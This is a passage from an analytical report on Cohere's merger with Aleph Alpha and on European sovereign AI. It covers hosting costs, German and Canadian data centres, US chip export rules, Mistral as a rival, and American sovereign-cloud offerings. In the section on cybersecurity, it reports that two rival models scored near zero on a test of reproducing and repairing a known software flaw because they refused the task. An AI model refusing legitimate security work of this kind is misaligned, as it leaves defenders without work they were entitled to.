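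To run Command A+ itself, the ministry would want at least two servers with two H100s each, so that the service keeps running if one fails. If each server costs $100,000 and lasts four years, electricity costs $10,000 a year, and engineers' time costs $200,000 a year, the ministry would spend $260,000 a year. Owning the servers would then become cheaper than using the API at about 15 million requests a year. About 3,400 employees would make that many requests if each made 20 a day for 220 working days.

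Model Vault lies between the two. Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* lists Command A+ at $57.50 an hour for one instance (one running copy), or $504,000 for a year of continuous use. Customers can pause a model to save money. If Cohere charged nothing during pauses, a ministry that ran the model for ten hours each working day would pay $127,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Requests a year to match the API | Employees at 20 requests a day |
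|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers | $260,000 | 15 million | 3,400 |
| Model Vault, day and night | $504,000 | 29 million | 6,500 |
| Model Vault, ten hours on working days | $127,000 | 7.2 million | 1,600 |

The prices are from August 2026, and Cohere has since started describing its charges per chip, so the vault figures could change. They also assume that one instance can handle the load, which Cohere determines with each customer in a trial. None of the three includes the search models or North, which has no public price. Renting medium-sized instances of the previous Embed and Rerank models would add $65,000 a year.

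Engineers account for more than three-quarters of the cost of owning the servers, so ownership suits large customers better. With 10,000 employees, the ministry would pay $770,000 a year for the API. It could instead triple its servers for a total of $380,000, provided the same engineers could look after them.

Cohere's own case for ownership looks much stronger than this. Cohere's *The total cost of AI ownership* (2026) cites an analysis by the server maker Lenovo, in which a million tokens cost $0.11 on owned hardware, $0.89 on rented cloud servers and about $2 through a frontier lab's API. Cohere admits that these are a vendor's figures and assume constant heavy use. In the same analysis, owning an eight-chip server becomes cheaper than renting one at about four hours of use a day. A ministry that uses the server eight hours a day, 220 days a year, averages 4.8 hours a day, just above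 that threshold.

The break-even point also depends on the API price, which Cohere doesn't control because anyone may host Command A+. If another company offered the model for 50 cents per million tokens, the ministry would need about 95 million requests a year before its own servers saved money. Its four chips probably couldn't process that many, so it would pay extra to keep its files on its own servers.

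## The data centres and chips behind the combined company

A ministry can run Command A+ on four of its own chips, but Cohere needs thousands to train new models and to serve customers that don't want their own hardware. It rents these chips from other companies. In Germany, it plans to use the cloud service of Schwarz Group, the lead investor in its Series E. In North America, its largest published computing contract is with an American operator. The AI chips will almost certainly be American-designed, whoever runs the servers.

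### Why a supermarket group runs a cloud

Schwarz Group originally built its cloud service, STACKIT, for its own use. The group wanted to process data from its thousands of Lidl and Kaufland shops securely and within data protection law, says Christian Müller, co-chief executive of its IT arm, Schwarz Digits, in Saarland University's *Sovereign platform*. The group now sells the same service to other companies and public bodies.

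The group has since become much more ambitious. *Cohere's new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes Schwarz Digits executive Robert Jozic as saying in Montreal in September, "The intention is to become a hyperscaler." STACKIT has four data centres in Germany and Austria, and since a deal in May it has also run services from data centres belonging to the Dutch telecoms company KPN. This network is tiny compared with Amazon's or Microsoft's, so STACKIT competes on sovereignty instead of size.

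Schwarz Digits' *Der Sovereign Stack im Public Sector* advertises STACKIT as free of dependence on the US CLOUD Act. This is mostly right, since STACKIT has a German owner and its servers are in Europe. But Lidl, which belongs to the same group, has had shops in the United States since 2017, and this gives American courts power over at least one company in the group. A US court would still have to find that Lidl's American subsidiary controls data held by its German sister company, which would be hard to show for a ministry's files.

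### The data centre at Lübbenau

Schwarz Digits broke ground in November 2025 on its largest data centre, on the site of a former power plant in Lübbenau, south of Berlin. The whole project will cost €11 billion, more than twice what Cohere hopes to raise in its Series E. Schwarz Digits' *Ground-breaking ceremony in Lübbenau* (2025) gives an initial power connection of about 200 megawatts and room for up to 100,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Hemmadi reports 240 megawatts, which could grow to 1.1 gigawatts.

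The first three modules should be ready by the end of 2027. The full plan has six buildings, according to *Construction Underway on Huge German Data Center* by Germany's trade agency, GTAI, so the site will probably open with far fewer than 100,000 chips. On 18 August 2026, visitors saw the completed shells of two modules, Lausitzer Rundschau's *Rechenzentrum in Lübbenau* reports.

According to Baltic News' *Massive new data centre to be built in Germany*, construction will take about €2.5 billion of the budget, without government funding, and the rest will go on IT equipment. The equipment budget is therefore €8.5 billion, or €85,000 per chip including its share of the servers and network. More than three-quarters of Germany's best-known investment in digital sovereignty will go on equipment, and much of that money will leave Europe.

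Schwarz Digits may have to install fewer than 100,000 chips or enlarge the power connection. A 200-megawatt supply would give each of the 100,000 chips 2 kilowatts, including cooling. Nvidia's 72-chip racks from 2025 draw about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip before cooling, and its later chips need more.

The group plans a second large site at Dummerstorf, near Rostock. APA-OTS's *Mecklenburg-Vorpommern und Unternehmen der Schwarz Gruppe schließen wegweisende Partnerschaft* (2026) describes an investment of up to €5.6 billion for 240 megawatts by 2033, subject to permits. Each megawatt would cost less than half as much as at Lübbenau. The lower cost suggests a larger share of ordinary cloud servers, although the group has not decided on the mix of chips.

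These costs help explain why Schwarz Group wants an AI company on its cloud. If Lübbenau is fully equipped and the equipment lasts five years, it will lose about €1.7 billion in value a year, whether or not anyone rents it. Cohere is far too small to fill the site alone, since its estimated recurring revenue of $424 million is about a fifth of that sum. It is useful to Schwarz Group mainly because it can attract other customers. A ministry has little use for rented chips alone, but it might rent many of them to run an assistant for its staff.

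### What Cohere has agreed to run on STACKIT

The companies have published very little about the arrangement. In April they said the combined company would "deploy a sovereign offering" on STACKIT, and the heads of Schwarz Digits called the service the "technical backbone" of the venture. Neither statement commits Cohere to a number of chips, an amount of money or a date. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) that Schwarz Group will supply the new company with computing power through STACKIT, but gives no amount.

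Cohere seems free to use other clouds. In its version of the April announcement, Schwarz Digits promises customers an alternative to dependence on any "single vendor or infrastructure stack", which suggests that the contract is not exclusive. Cohere's finance chief spoke to Mukherjee and Ersen only of "working with European infrastructure". In October, weeks after signing the merger agreement, Cohere rented a large amount of computing capacity from an American company. An unpublished clause could still reserve some German public-sector work for STACKIT.

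STACKIT could be a good substitute for a German ministry's own servers. The data would stay in Germany or Austria, and a German company would run the machines. STACKIT could also legally keep Command A+ running if Cohere withdrew. The weak point is administration, because if Cohere's engineers in San Francisco or New York have remote access, a US court may be able to reach the system through them. A ministry would therefore need to know who holds the administrator accounts.

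### Computing in Canada and the United States

In December 2024, Ottawa promised up to C$240 million towards the data centre that is Cohere's best-known Canadian site. CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out Nvidia chips and has Nvidia as a shareholder, operates the site. Canadian public money for sovereign AI is therefore helping to pay for a data centre run by an American company.

In a second arrangement, four Canadian companies announced in June 2026 that they would build sovereign AI infrastructure in Canada, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026). Cohere values its agreement with Bell AI Fabric, the AI computing business of the telecoms company Bell, at C$309 million. The other partners are the server maker Hypertec and the computing provider BUZZ HPC. Bell is also a customer of Cohere, and its venture arm invested in the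 Series E, so some of the money will return to the company it came from.

The contract with the American company, Boost Run, is more than twice as large, at $525.6 million. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports that each rack of servers will stay under contract for about five years, starting in the second quarter of 2027. The cost averages about $105 million a year, a quarter of Cohere's estimated recurring revenue. Boost Run was founded only in 2024, and Cohere can cancel and recover its advance payments if Boost Run has not delivered a minimum amount by 15 July 2027. The companies have not disclosed where the servers will be, but all of Boost Run's known sites are in the United States.

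| Arrangement | Operator's home | Location | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave data centre | United States | Canada | C$725 million for the whole project |
| Bell AI Fabric | Canada | Canada | C$309 million |
| Boost Run | United States | Undisclosed | $525.6 million (about C$736 million) |
| STACKIT | Germany | Germany and Austria | None |

The site's operator, CoreWeave, is American, which weakens the sovereignty claim on two of the five questions. The CLOUD Act covers data that CoreWeave controls in Canada, and a US order could force the company to stop serving Cohere. These risks matter less if Cohere uses the site for training, as the project's title in the federal register suggests by referring to advancing AI models. The servers would then hold training text and unfinished weights, and probably few customer files. Losing the site would delay Cohere's next model but would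 not affect models that customers already run.

If Cohere also runs customers' queries on CoreWeave's servers, the objection is much stronger. A Canadian ministry that chose Cohere to escape American jurisdiction would be subject to it again, perhaps without knowing. Cohere could avoid this by keeping sensitive customers on Bell's servers, even if it trains its models with American operators, but it does not appear to have published such a rule.

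The location still gives Canada some protection. Servers in Ontario are within reach of Canadian courts and police, and in an emergency the government could try to have Canadian engineers take over the site, which it could not do with servers in Texas. Ottawa's published condition on C$1.7 billion of computing by 2030 secures this protection because it concerns where the computing is, but it does not require a Canadian operator.

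Schwarz Digits may offer Cohere another source of computing capacity. Jozic told Hemmadi that the company was considering capacity in Canada, possibly with a local telecoms partner. A German operator would still be foreign to a Canadian ministry, but US courts would have less power over it than over CoreWeave.

### From Nvidia to Taiwan to Washington

Replacing every American operator would still leave the combined company dependent on American chip designers. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of the processors that train and run large models. TSMC, the world's largest contract chip manufacturer, makes most of them in Taiwan. The main alternative for a Western buyer is AMD, which is also American, also relies on TSMC and, like Nvidia, owns shares in Cohere. In October 2026 Schwarz Digits and the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to coordinate their computing capacity and hardware spending,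 but "Souveräne Cloud", published in *manage it*, stresses that this is a plan and does not prove that capacity is available. A Japanese partner could also make STACKIT less dependent on American server makers, but this would not replace Nvidia's chips.

US export law can apply to these chips even when they are made in Taiwan, because the design and the design software are American, and it continues to apply after the chips reach Germany. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Canada and Germany were exempt, but Austria, where STACKIT also has servers, was not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

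Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import.

The rule will have little effect on Cohere or STACKIT, whose customers are mainly Western governments and companies. Running a Chinese open-weight model for a German ministry also seems to fall outside it, because the customer is German. But the principle matters to both companies, because the US government is claiming a say in who may use computers that foreign companies own outside the United States. If it can require a licence because a customer is Chinese, it could later write a rule about other customers or uses.

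### Buying chips and running them

If a German data centre breaks such a rule, American officials can fine the owner's American business or forbid Nvidia to sell the owner anything more, but they cannot simply switch the data centre off. Their power over chips already in use therefore comes largely from the owner's need to buy more.

An installed chip would keep working through an export ban because the electricity, cooling and software it needs don't have to come from Nvidia each day. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch" for disabling them remotely. But members of Congress proposed that year requiring exported AI chips to verify their location, and a later law might also require a way to disable them. European buyers would do well to insist on contracts that rule out remote disabling and, where possible, technical tests to check for it.

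Data-centre hardware wears out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip and none were replaced, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 62,000 left after five years (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). The real loss would be smaller, because technicians can repair many faults and answering questions usually strains the hardware less than training does.

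Nvidia also supplies the software that models need to run on its chips. Without updates, the owner would have to live with any security holes that researchers found, and new models might need a newer version. A ministry with an air-gapped system could tolerate this for years, but a public cloud such as STACKIT could not wait nearly as long, because many customers share its machines.

Cohere itself would suffer first, because it has to keep training. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. Cohere's models are already well behind the best, and with a similar delay it could lose customers who were still happy with its old ones.

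### What independence remains

Sceptics can fairly object that Europe's sovereign AI depends on chips from the United States, the country it wants to be independent of. Their case is strongest at Lübbenau, which does not yet have installed chips that could keep running if exports stopped. If the US government blocked exports before Schwarz Digits had equipped the halls, the group would be left with expensive, empty buildings. Even a threat to delay deliveries might win Washington concessions on trade or digital rules without shutting down any running systems.

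Europe has some leverage in return. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to make advanced chips, and ASML needs optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. A full break between the United States and Europe would therefore damage American chip companies too. But only governments could use this leverage, and they would use it for much larger purposes than protecting Cohere's chip deliveries.

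The case for partial control is that it protects best against the most likely dangers. US investigators routinely serve warrants on cloud companies. Orders to cut off a particular customer are much rarer, and a chip embargo against Germany or Canada would be a historic break between allies. A German ministry that runs Cohere's model on its own servers, even if every chip in them is American, is well protected against warrants and cutoff orders and would have several years to respond to an embargo.

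Cohere's claim to offer countries an independent source of new models is weaker, because it depends on American chips for every generation and on American operators for much of its known computing. More contracts like Bell's would reduce its dependence on American operators, but nothing the company has announced would reduce its dependence on American chips. Its customers can soften the effect of that dependence cheaply. For example, a ministry that runs Command A+ on two servers could buy a third for about $100,000 and keep it for spare parts.

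## Mistral as the European rival

Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company sells language models to much the same customers as Cohere, and in autumn 2026 investors valued the two almost equally. Mistral probably has more revenue, trains its models on its own chips and does far more business with the French state. The German government has plans with both companies.

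### The €3 billion round

On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion (about $24 billion). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round with the American investor PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the roughly €5 billion fund so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

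Without the new money, Mistral was worth about €18 billion, or $20.9 billion. Seven weeks later, investors in Cohere agreed on $20.5 billion.

The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML led Mistral's previous round in September 2025, paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and becoming its main shareholder, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). That round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. The valuation has nearly doubled since, but part of the increase is the new cash. The existing shares gained about 54% (€18 billion ÷ €11.7 billion).

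In February 2026, Mensch put Mistral's annualised revenue at more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier (Sharecast News, 2026). Finance chief Johan Bergqvist said in September that Mistral's annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by year-end, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. As of early December, Mistral does not appear to have confirmed reaching that level.

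In May, the company had instead described its goal as €1 billion in revenue for 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe*. If ARR rose steadily from $400 million to $1 billion over the year, Mistral would book about $700 million (€600 million) in revenue. Either the May target also referred to ARR, or the company has lowered its expectations.

If the September forecast is right, Mistral's ARR was around $730 million when the round closed, and investors valued the company at about 29 times that. Cohere's investors valued it at about 48 times its estimated ARR. Mistral therefore looks cheaper, but some of its revenue may come from renting out computing capacity, which usually earns lower margins than software. Mistral does not appear to have published a breakdown of its revenue.

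### How Mistral earns its money

Mistral first became known for models anyone could download. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* explains that Mistral lost its lead in open models to the Chinese company DeepSeek in the winter of 2024–25. Mistral then turned to private deployments, software tools and help with installation. Cohere had shifted towards private deployments a few months earlier.

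Customers can now pay Mistral by the amount of text to use its hosted models, or subscribe to Vibe, an assistant that carries out longer tasks for employees. They can also build their own agents with Studio or train a model on their own data with Forge. Mistral's engineers help large customers do this. Bergqvist compared the company to a mix of Palantir and Anthropic, according to Euractiv's *Das französische KI-Unternehmen Mistral wird nach Finanzierungsrunde mit 21 Milliarden Euro bewertet*. Palantir is known for placing its engineers with customers for long periods.

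Mistral released its newest large model, Large 4, as a preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. The licence lets companies use, change and pass on the model, even commercially, but anyone who sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, points out that this mainly affects cloud companies, including European ones. A German ministry could run Large 4 on its own servers for free, but STACKIT could not sell it as a hosted service without Mistral's permission. Cohere's largest model, Command A+, is more open because anyone may host it.

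The licence could also cause trouble for public IT centres, which often run software for many authorities. A centre that offered Large 4 to ministries through an API might count as a hosting business. Mistral's terms vary by model, so customers have to check them each time. The *Modified MIT License* (2025), for example, excluded companies with monthly revenue above $20 million, so a large bank could not have used a model under that licence for free.

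Large 4 is cheap to use over the internet. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, about half what it charged at the preview three weeks earlier. A request with 5,000 tokens of documents and a 500-token answer costs just under half a cent, compared with 1.75 cents for Cohere's older Command A. The difference will be smaller in practice, because customers also pay for the reasoning Large 4 writes out before it answers.

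Cohere has the advantage when customers run models on their own servers. According to Cornelißen, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips, while Command A+ fits on two of the older, smaller H100s. A compressed version of Large 4 still needs four newer-generation chips.

### Building data centres instead of renting them

Mensch told an audience in Paris in May that a company that supplies AI to businesses needs "to own the full stack", VentureBeat reports. In February Mistral had announced a €1.2 billion investment in data centres and computing in Sweden. It also borrowed €723 million from seven banks to expand its infrastructure, according to Techzine.

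Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in what it calls its own data centres in Europe. Cohere rents its computing, partly from American operators. It therefore has less debt than Mistral and more freedom to change operators, but US courts and officials have more power over its suppliers. Both companies depend equally on Nvidia for new chips.

In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars renting Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and to offer Mistral's models to its own customers. The agreement lowers the risk that Mistral will be left with unused data centres and bank debt, but an American hyperscaler is now helping to pay for infrastructure that Mistral advertises as independent. Renting chips gives Microsoft no right to other customers' files, though Mistral would struggle to replace such a large customer if Microsoft left.

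### What public bodies have signed

The French armed forces are Mistral's most important known public customer. Their AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with the company in March 2025, according to the French Armed Forces Ministry. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that a three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December. The agreement lets the armed forces and related bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, use Mistral's models, software and services, according to Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

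Mistral will install its products on France's own infrastructure, so the ministry can keep control of the data and of how the products are run. Like most framework agreements, this one probably guarantees few orders. AMIAD and Mistral also do joint research on robotics and on AI built into equipment, according to Mistral (2026).

For civilian ministries, the state's digital directorate arranged to test Mistral's proprietary models in several government products until June 2026, according to the French Economy Ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). By September the government was introducing a tool based on Mistral's models in part of the administration, Euractiv reports.

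The main French contract with a published price was for Mistral's products but went to other companies. Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution, awarded the framework agreement to the IT companies Sopra Steria and Computacenter, according to ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026). They will presumably keep part of the money for their own work. Mistral's private contracts are even harder to value. In late May it announced agreements with BMW, Airbus and the energy company EDF without giving detailed amounts.

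Luxembourg is both a customer and a shareholder of Mistral. Its government signed a multi-year partnership and a defence contract with the company in 2025, according to the Luxembourg Government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025). It then invested in Mistral's September 2026 funding round. Luxembourg officials who choose software face the same conflict of interest as their Canadian counterparts.

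### Where Mistral meets Cohere in Germany

The Franco-German plan to use Mistral and SAP in public administration dates from November 2025. It covers software that sorts invoices and checks accounts, as well as agents that draft documents and help citizens with forms. BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025) promised a binding agreement by mid-2026 and first uses between 2026 and 2030. Neither government appears to have announced signing that agreement by early December 2026.

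SAP's own agreement with Mistral is more concrete. SAP (2025) said it would put Mistral's Studio and assistant on its cloud platform, sell jointly with Mistral and build products for public services, starting in Germany. Many German authorities already use SAP to manage their finances and staff. If Mistral's models come with that software, an authority may never hold a separate competition between Mistral and Cohere.

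The closest thing to a direct contest is a German federal contract for a shared AI platform. *Germany Stack* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that the government awarded about €250 million to two groups of companies in May 2026. One consists of SAP and T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm. The other includes Schwarz Digits, which belongs to Cohere's lead investor. Google and the German IT company adesso had challenged the tender but withdrew their complaints, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to build sovereign AI platform for the German federal government*.

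Partners of both Mistral and Cohere therefore won part of the work, though neither developer is in the winning groups. The platform will serve federal, state and local authorities, and its first uses include processing documents and summarising text, services that both developers sell. The two will then compete on the platform itself, where officials or their IT departments will choose which models to run.

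Mistral and Cohere do not appear to have bid against each other under their own names in any public tender. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha have shared a customer, the state of Baden-Württemberg, whose F13 assistant ran models from both in 2024. The state is free to change models, which could hurt Mistral as easily as Aleph Alpha.

The two companies are also moving into cybersecurity. Cohere bought AISLE, while Mistral advertises Large 4 to security teams whose work other models refuse to do. One test requires a model to reproduce a known software flaw and then repair it. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. A customer that holds the weights can set its own rules for such work. But attackers can download the weights too, and Mistral has acknowledged that the model could make attacks easier.

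### The two companies side by side

| | Mistral | Cohere, including Aleph Alpha where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | About $20.9 billion (September 2026) | $20.5 billion, probably including Aleph Alpha (October 2026) |
| New money | €3 billion ($3.5 billion) raised | Up to $5 billion sought |
| ARR | Over $400 million in February 2026; $1 billion forecast for December | About $424 million in September 2026 (estimate) |
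| Growth | 20-fold in the year to February 2026 | More than 2.6-fold in the year to September 2026 |
| Ownership | ASML about 11% in 2025; Samsung's stake unpublished | Reportedly majority Canadian; Schwarz Group about 4% if the round fills |
| State role | Luxembourg, the French state bank Bpifrance and an EU-backed fund hold shares | Canada invests up to $1.14 billion; Germany plans a one-euro stake with special rights |
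| Computing | Own chips in Europe | Rented in Canada and from a US company; STACKIT planned |
| Licence of largest model | Free, except for companies that sell model hosting | Free for any use |
| Named customers | Airbus, ASML, AXA, BMW, HSBC, TotalEnergies | Bell Canada, Fujitsu, PwC, RBC, TD, TKMS |

The growth figures exaggerate Mistral's lead over Cohere because Mistral started from only $20 million in ARR. Mistral added about $380 million in the year to February, and Cohere, by the best available estimate, added roughly $260 million in the year to September.

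Mistral's and Cohere's best-known customers don't overlap. Mistral's are mostly large European industrial companies and banks, and Cohere's are mostly Canadian. Each also does business in the other's home region. Landauro and Howcroft report that Mistral is growing particularly fast in Asia and North America. TKMS, which builds submarines in Germany, has chosen Cohere.

### The five questions put to Mistral

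A customer that runs Large 4 on its own servers does as well on the five questions as one that runs Command A+, and both depend on their suppliers for new versions.

Customers that want Mistral to host Large 4 have to choose the location carefully, because Mistral plans to offer the model in several regions. In the European version, Mistral runs everything itself under European law, without American cloud companies. But Mistral could still switch the service off, and its growing American business might give a US court some power over it. Cohere's US offices create the same legal risk.

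Customers who buy Large 4 through Microsoft lose much of this protection, because an American company then operates the model. Mistral also sold earlier models through Amazon. These sales do not affect a ministry that runs Mistral's models itself, but they mean that a label such as "European AI" does not show who can read the data.

Mistral's ownership is more European than Cohere's, but not entirely European. Samsung's new stake must be below about 14%, because the entire €3 billion investment bought only that much. American shareholders include Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, through its funds, the asset manager BlackRock. As with Cohere, these minority stakes do not expose customers' files, but some investors may hold unpublished rights over a sale of the company.

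France can review and block a non-EU takeover of a company with sensitive technology, which gives Mistral's customers some protection. A stock market listing would make Mistral's shareholders harder to predict. Bergqvist called a listing an option for the future but said Mistral was not in talks about one.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could turn these differences into a commercial advantage for Mistral. Its own cloud could probably meet the ownership test for the third level if its foreign investors have no veto over important decisions, while Cohere would need the Commission to recognise Canada. Even Mistral may struggle to meet the fourth level's rule on software components, because its chips run Nvidia's software.

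### One European champion or several

The best argument for backing one company is the cost of training. Mistral and Cohere each pay for chips, data and researchers to build similar general-purpose models. Large 4 scored 26 points on a recent version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind the best Chinese open models listed by Cornelißen, at 32, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 59. A single company could put both budgets into one training run. It could also collect all the government orders and give authorities just one product to learn.

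But pooling the money would not bring Europe close to the leading American laboratories. Based on their latest funding rounds, the two companies are together worth about $50 billion, if Cohere fills its round. Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about 20 times as much. A merged company might catch up with the best Chinese open models, which would be useful, but its customers can already download those models for free.

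Relying on a single champion would also leave Europe without a homegrown alternative if that company faltered. Germany saw this risk in 2024, when Aleph Alpha, its national favourite, gave up competing with the best models. Authorities that could switch to Mistral's models lost little. If Europe had put all its support into Aleph Alpha, they would have had to turn to American or Chinese models.

Free models from China and America already give European authorities an alternative source of models, and they keep prices down. But an authority also wants a company that will install and repair the software and can be held to account in a friendly country's courts, which downloaded weights don't provide. A second supplier such as Cohere is most valuable for meeting these needs, and it doesn't have to train the best model to do so.

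Bergqvist argues that Europe needs its own AI provider because politics can affect access to foreign ones. In June 2026 the US government had limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's advanced models. His argument supports having at least one European company, but it doesn't support limiting Europe to one. European governments are supporting both Mistral and Cohere. The EU-backed fund and Luxembourg have invested in Mistral, while Germany wants special rights in Cohere alongside its plan with Mistral.

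Two suppliers are better for Europe, provided that authorities buy systems in which they can replace the model. F13 shows that this is practical. Governments could reduce duplication by sharing data centres, which are the most expensive part, while the suppliers compete on models and service.

The EU's rules might still leave only one supplier for the most sensitive work. If a tender required a cloud service at the fourth level, which is closed to providers under Canadian control, Cohere could compete only by supplying its model to a European operator, such as STACKIT, that met the requirements itself.

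## The US cloud companies and AI labs as competitors

Few public contracts so far require a European owner, so Cohere and Mistral usually have to compete with American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have each built versions of their clouds that limit what staff in the United States can see and do. OpenAI is planning a service with SAP for German authorities, while Anthropic sells to foreign governments and banks largely through the cloud companies. These suppliers have better models than Cohere, but customers that want the most isolation often can't get the best of those models.

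### Amazon's cloud in Brandenburg

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. According to Amazon (2026), the site is physically and logically separate from the company's other clouds, and only EU residents operate it. Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* adds that they can do so only from within the EU. A German parent company and three German subsidiaries run the service, under managers who are EU citizens. Amazon owns all four companies and employs three of the five advisory board members.

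Amazon says the cloud could keep running indefinitely if it lost communication with the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff could maintain it using a copy of the source code. A US order to stop serving a customer would be harder to withstand, because the German managers would have to defy Amazon to keep serving the customer. European law might require them to do so, but no such case has arisen yet.

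Researchers at the University of Cologne concluded that US authorities can demand data on a European subsidiary's servers if the American parent controls the data. Their legal opinion, written for Germany's interior ministry, became public in December 2025.

Amazon's answer is mainly technical. Customers can keep their encryption keys in separate hardware, and Amazon says its server design prevents its own employees from reading data during processing. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that in May 2026 Amazon promised a new system for language models that never shows questions or answers to operators. If that works, a court order to Amazon would produce little that anyone could read.

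Amazon's sovereign cloud offers a modest choice of models. In May Amazon said it would add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI over the following months. The announced additions did not include Anthropic's Claude, which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists for US government customers along with models from OpenAI and xAI. A German ministry using the sovereign cloud would therefore choose mostly among models it could download and run itself. It could also install Command A+ there, although the compressed version would need at least five of the small Nvidia L4 chips that Amazon has added.

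### Microsoft's clouds and local models

Microsoft offers its strongest models in its ordinary European data centres. Microsoft staff living in Europe control remote access by engineers elsewhere, and customers can keep encryption keys in their own hardware. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and can keep the processing within the EU, as InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) explains. A European bank can use models well ahead of Cohere's without sending data outside the EU, but an American company operates the whole service.

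A customer that wants more control can install Microsoft's cloud software, Azure Local, on its own servers, where its own staff operate the system and hold the keys. In February 2026 Microsoft added support for running large models there without any outside connection, at first for selected customers. The models are mainly open-weight and do not appear to include OpenAI's most capable ones. This arrangement does about as well on the five questions as a private deployment from Cohere. The models are also of similar quality, so Microsoft loses its main advantage.

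Microsoft also licenses its technology to local companies. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, uses it to serve public bodies in Germany, and Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does the same in France. The local companies employ the staff who run the services, and Microsoft supplies the software and updates.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never receive French citizens' data from Microsoft without the French government's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened and that Microsoft examines each request and resists unfounded ones.

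Any company under US jurisdiction would have to give the same answer because of the CLOUD Act, though critics treated the testimony as an admission. It was still useful to Microsoft's competitors because it gave purchasing officers a one-sentence legal argument they could quote. That argument applies to data that Microsoft holds in readable form, and much less to a disconnected system that the customer runs with its own staff and encryption keys.

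### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

A dispute over an email account raised the question of who can switch off a service. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. That May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Khan switched to a Swiss provider.

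Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". That wording doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court closed the official's account. Either way, the pressure came from the US government, because US sanctions forbid American companies to serve sanctioned people.

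A clearer case came in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with a Russian shareholder, because the EU had imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Sanctions from outside a supplier's home country can therefore also trigger a cutoff.

In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European governments by promising to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud, and to store copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. These promises help against a political cutoff of a whole country, but they would do little for one official under sanctions, because Microsoft would break US law by continuing to serve that person.

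### Google's air-gapped Gemini

Google does better than its American rivals at offering a leading model on an isolated system. Customers of its air-gapped system receive servers and cloud software that work without a connection to the internet or to Google. The customer or a contractor can operate the system and hold the encryption keys. Google has offered its Gemini models on the system since August 2025.

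The weights are stored in the customer's building, but Google protects them so that the customer can run the model but cannot copy or change it. If Google withdrew, the installed version would probably keep working for some time, but the customer would get no updates or spare parts, and its right to use the model would end with the contract. Anyone with a copy of Command A+ can keep using it forever and hire another company to maintain it.

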